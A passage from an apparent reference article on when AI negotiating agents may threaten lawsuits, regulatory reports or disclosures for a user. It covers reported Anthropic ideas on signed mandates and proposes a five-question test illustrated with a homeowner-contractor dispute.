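Anthropic may be working on more specific rules. The Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (October 18, 2026), summarized in NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, describes discussions between the company and law firms. Two people familiar with Anthropic's thinking said it wanted to learn how lawyers represent a client in a negotiation while still respecting a fair outcome. The company is also considering how often an agent should consult its user and how far it should trust other agents.

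One idea Anthropic has reportedly considered is a digitally signed document that would confirm the user's instructions and aims and the rules the agent must follow. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* compares it to a power of attorney. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, from the French technology site Clubic, compares it to a mandate under the French Civil Code, which lets one person act for another only within agreed limits. Clubic adds that the comparison isn't exact because an AI agent isn't a person. Anthropic declined to comment to the Financial Times, and the reports don't say it has introduced such a system.

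A signed mandate would settle some questions about responsibility. If the homeowner's mandate allows her agent to threaten only a lawsuit over the repairs, the contractor can see that she authorized message A. If he receives message D, he can see that the agent has exceeded its authority and contact her before paying anyone. The mandate would also give a court better evidence of what she intended than her memory of a conversation with a chatbot.

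The mandate should list the threats that the agent may make, because "all lawful means" would have the same problem as "whatever it takes". The contractor should see only the part that shows what the agent may do. If the mandate also includes her aims, the full text might reveal that she would settle for $1,500. Her signature can't make a wrongful threat acceptable, and if the mandate authorized message D, a prosecutor could use it as evidence.

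Another idea from Anthropic's research on the book exchange, Realtid reports, is to certify AI agents the way regulators license stockbrokers. The researchers also suggested testing whether an agent has understood its client. Such a test would be useful before an agent makes a threat, because an agent that confuses "I want him to pay" with "I want him to suffer" could do a great deal of damage while acting under a valid mandate.

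### Five questions before a threat

Honesty, consideration and proper authority don't settle what an agent should do about message B or message C, but a more specific procedure could. The procedure below is this reference's own synthesis of the theories and legal tests, and no court or developer has adopted it. It covers threats to sue someone, report them or disclose information about them, but not threats to end a negotiation or take one's business elsewhere, since people can usually choose whom to deal with. So an employee can still threaten to leave unless she gets a raise she isn't owed.

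1. Does the target owe what the agent is demanding? The agent should have evidence that would convince a reasonable person, and should not ask for more than the evidence supports.
2. Does the threatened act concern the same dispute? This is the nexus test. White's theory gives the reason for it, which is that meeting the demand should remove a reason for carrying out the threat.
3. Does the principal intend to carry out this threat, and has she approved it? A general instruction to recover the money isn't enough. This question excludes bluffs, and also threats that no person has considered.
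4. Would the deal sell someone else's interest? Lindgren's theory is the main source of this question. It excludes payment for keeping quiet about a crime or a danger to other people.
5. Would the act be justified if the principal were not seeking payment for holding back? This comes from the threat principle and from Berman. For a lawsuit, it means asking whether the principal would have good reason to go straight to court.

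The agent should send a threat only if it passes on all five points. If the threat fails on any point, the agent can ask for the money without a threat, or threaten to sue if that would pass. If the agent lacks the facts to tell whether a threat passes, it should ask its principal.

The last two questions can have conflicting answers. The best reason to report a contractor to a licensing board is that other customers may be in danger. That reason justifies the report, but it also makes it wrong for the homeowner to sell her silence. A procedure that checked only whether the report was justified would approve message B most readily when the danger was greatest.

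In the table, "disputed" means that the theories give different answers.

| Message | Owed? | Same dispute? | Intended and approved? | Avoids selling others' interests? | Justified without seeking payment? | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sue over the work | Yes | Yes | Yes, once she approves | Yes | Yes | Send it |
| B: report the work to the licensing board | Yes | Yes | Yes, once she approves | Disputed | Yes | Normally send A instead |
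| C: report unrelated tax | Yes | No | Only if she approves | Disputed | Disputed | Refuse |
| D: tell his wife | No | No | Only if she approves | Disputed | Disputed | Refuse |
| E: sue, as a bluff | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Ask for payment without the threat |

Lindgren and Feinberg disagree about whether the homeowner would be selling someone else's interest, and Katz and Berman disagree about when the report or the disclosure would be justified. These disputes don't affect the result for messages C and D, because both fail the second question however the others are answered.

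Block would reject the procedure because he thinks people may sell their silence to someone who owes them nothing. Anyone who accepts his view of property will find the first two questions arbitrary. An AI company that acted on his view would still expose its users to prosecution.

Only message B's result depends on a disputed answer. It passes if the defect is minor and fails if the work is dangerous. Message A is the recommended choice in the table because an agent looking at photographs may not know which kind of defect it has found. The agent also has to check for stricter local rules, such as California's ban on lawyers using this kind of complaint as a bargaining tool.

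### Weak claimants

A rule like this takes leverage away from people with good claims. Suppose message A has a 30% chance of making the contractor pay $2,400, and a threat to tell his wife unless he pays the same sum has an 80% chance. On average, the homeowner would get $720 from the first and $1,920 from the second. By refusing to use the secret, her agent costs her an average of $1,200 and benefits a contractor who won't pay what he owes. A large company with good lawyers hardly needs such secrets, because its threats to sue are frightening enough.

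The rule does have the drawback that the objection describes, but it restricts stronger parties too. For example, a landlord's agent trying to collect $2,400 in unpaid rent might search old messages and find signs that the tenant has an immigration problem. Threatening to report it might work nearly every time, but the rule forbids the threat because the problem has nothing to do with the rent. Poor people also have secrets, and they often have more to lose if an official hears about them.

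A contest without such rules would not necessarily favour the weak either. Vaccaro, who led the negotiation tournament, told the Financial Times that AI agents could give expert help to people who have never been able to afford it. But The Insider reports that she also warned that inequality could grow if the best models go mainly to the wealthy. Stocker and Lehr also raise the possibility of an arms race between agents. If agents could use any secret they found, the side with the better agent would probably find more secrets to use.

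The procedure is harder to defend in the case of a worker whose employer hasn't paid her overtime. She can't afford to go to court, so telling her to sue instead isn't much help, and a threat to complain to the Labor Department may be the only one her employer takes seriously. She is owed the money, and the complaint would be about the same wages. But if her coworkers are also missing overtime, she would be trading away their interests too by promising to say nothing in exchange for her own pay.

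The worker's agent could avoid most of this problem with a narrower offer that settles her own claim but leaves her free to talk to her coworkers and answer an investigator's questions. The homeowner could change message B in the same way, by offering to drop her own complaint but not to hide a hazard. The employer would be buying less, so he might be less willing to pay. The worker could also complain without offering anything, because a labour agency may be able to recover her wages. This is the safer choice where the law forbids even the narrower threat.

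Cheaper legal help reduces the rule's drawback but doesn't remove it. An agent that can write message A for $1 may also be able to prepare the court papers, which would make the threat more believable. If most claimants had such help, they would have less need for other people's secrets.

### What the agent cannot check

The answers to the five questions depend on facts that an agent gets mainly from its principal. The homeowner may have photographed someone else's bathroom or agreed to a discount because of the defects. She may say that she intends to sue when she doesn't. Message E fails only because she told the agent the truth. A homeowner who knows the procedure will hide her real plans from her agent, which will then send the bluff in good faith.

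Clients lie to human lawyers too. Lawyers can't be certain of the facts, but they can look for obvious gaps, and an agent could do the same. It could ask for the contract, the invoices and a repair estimate, and check whether the dates agree. It could ask the homeowner when she would file her claim and whether she is willing to pay the court fee. If it has access to her past disputes, it could check whether she has repeatedly threatened to sue without filing. It should also claim only what it knows, for instance by writing that the homeowner reports a leak rather than that the contractor caused one.

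The homeowner could also sign a statement that her account is true and that she intends to sue. She could still lie, but she would then be responsible for the lie. Holding her responsible is fair to the contractor and to the company behind the agent, provided the company didn't design the agent to accept any story that led to a payment.

The procedure depends less on motives, which an agent can hardly ever verify. A homeowner who hates her contractor can still send message A if he owes her the money and she means to sue. This would be acceptable under Berman's 2011 theory, though it might not be under the 1998 version. An agent that tried to detect spite would probably refuse many people who had good claims and were merely angry.

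The agent will sometimes be wrong, so it also matters what happens if the principal carries out the threat. If the homeowner sues over a false story, the contractor can show a judge that his work was sound. Defending himself will take time and money, but a court will examine the evidence before he has to pay. A licensing board may also investigate before it punishes him, although a complaint could hurt his business in the meantime. If the agent is wrong about an affair and the homeowner tells the contractor's wife, nobody checks the facts first. An agent that can't verify what its principal tells it therefore has another reason to prefer threatening a lawsuit to threatening to reveal an affair.
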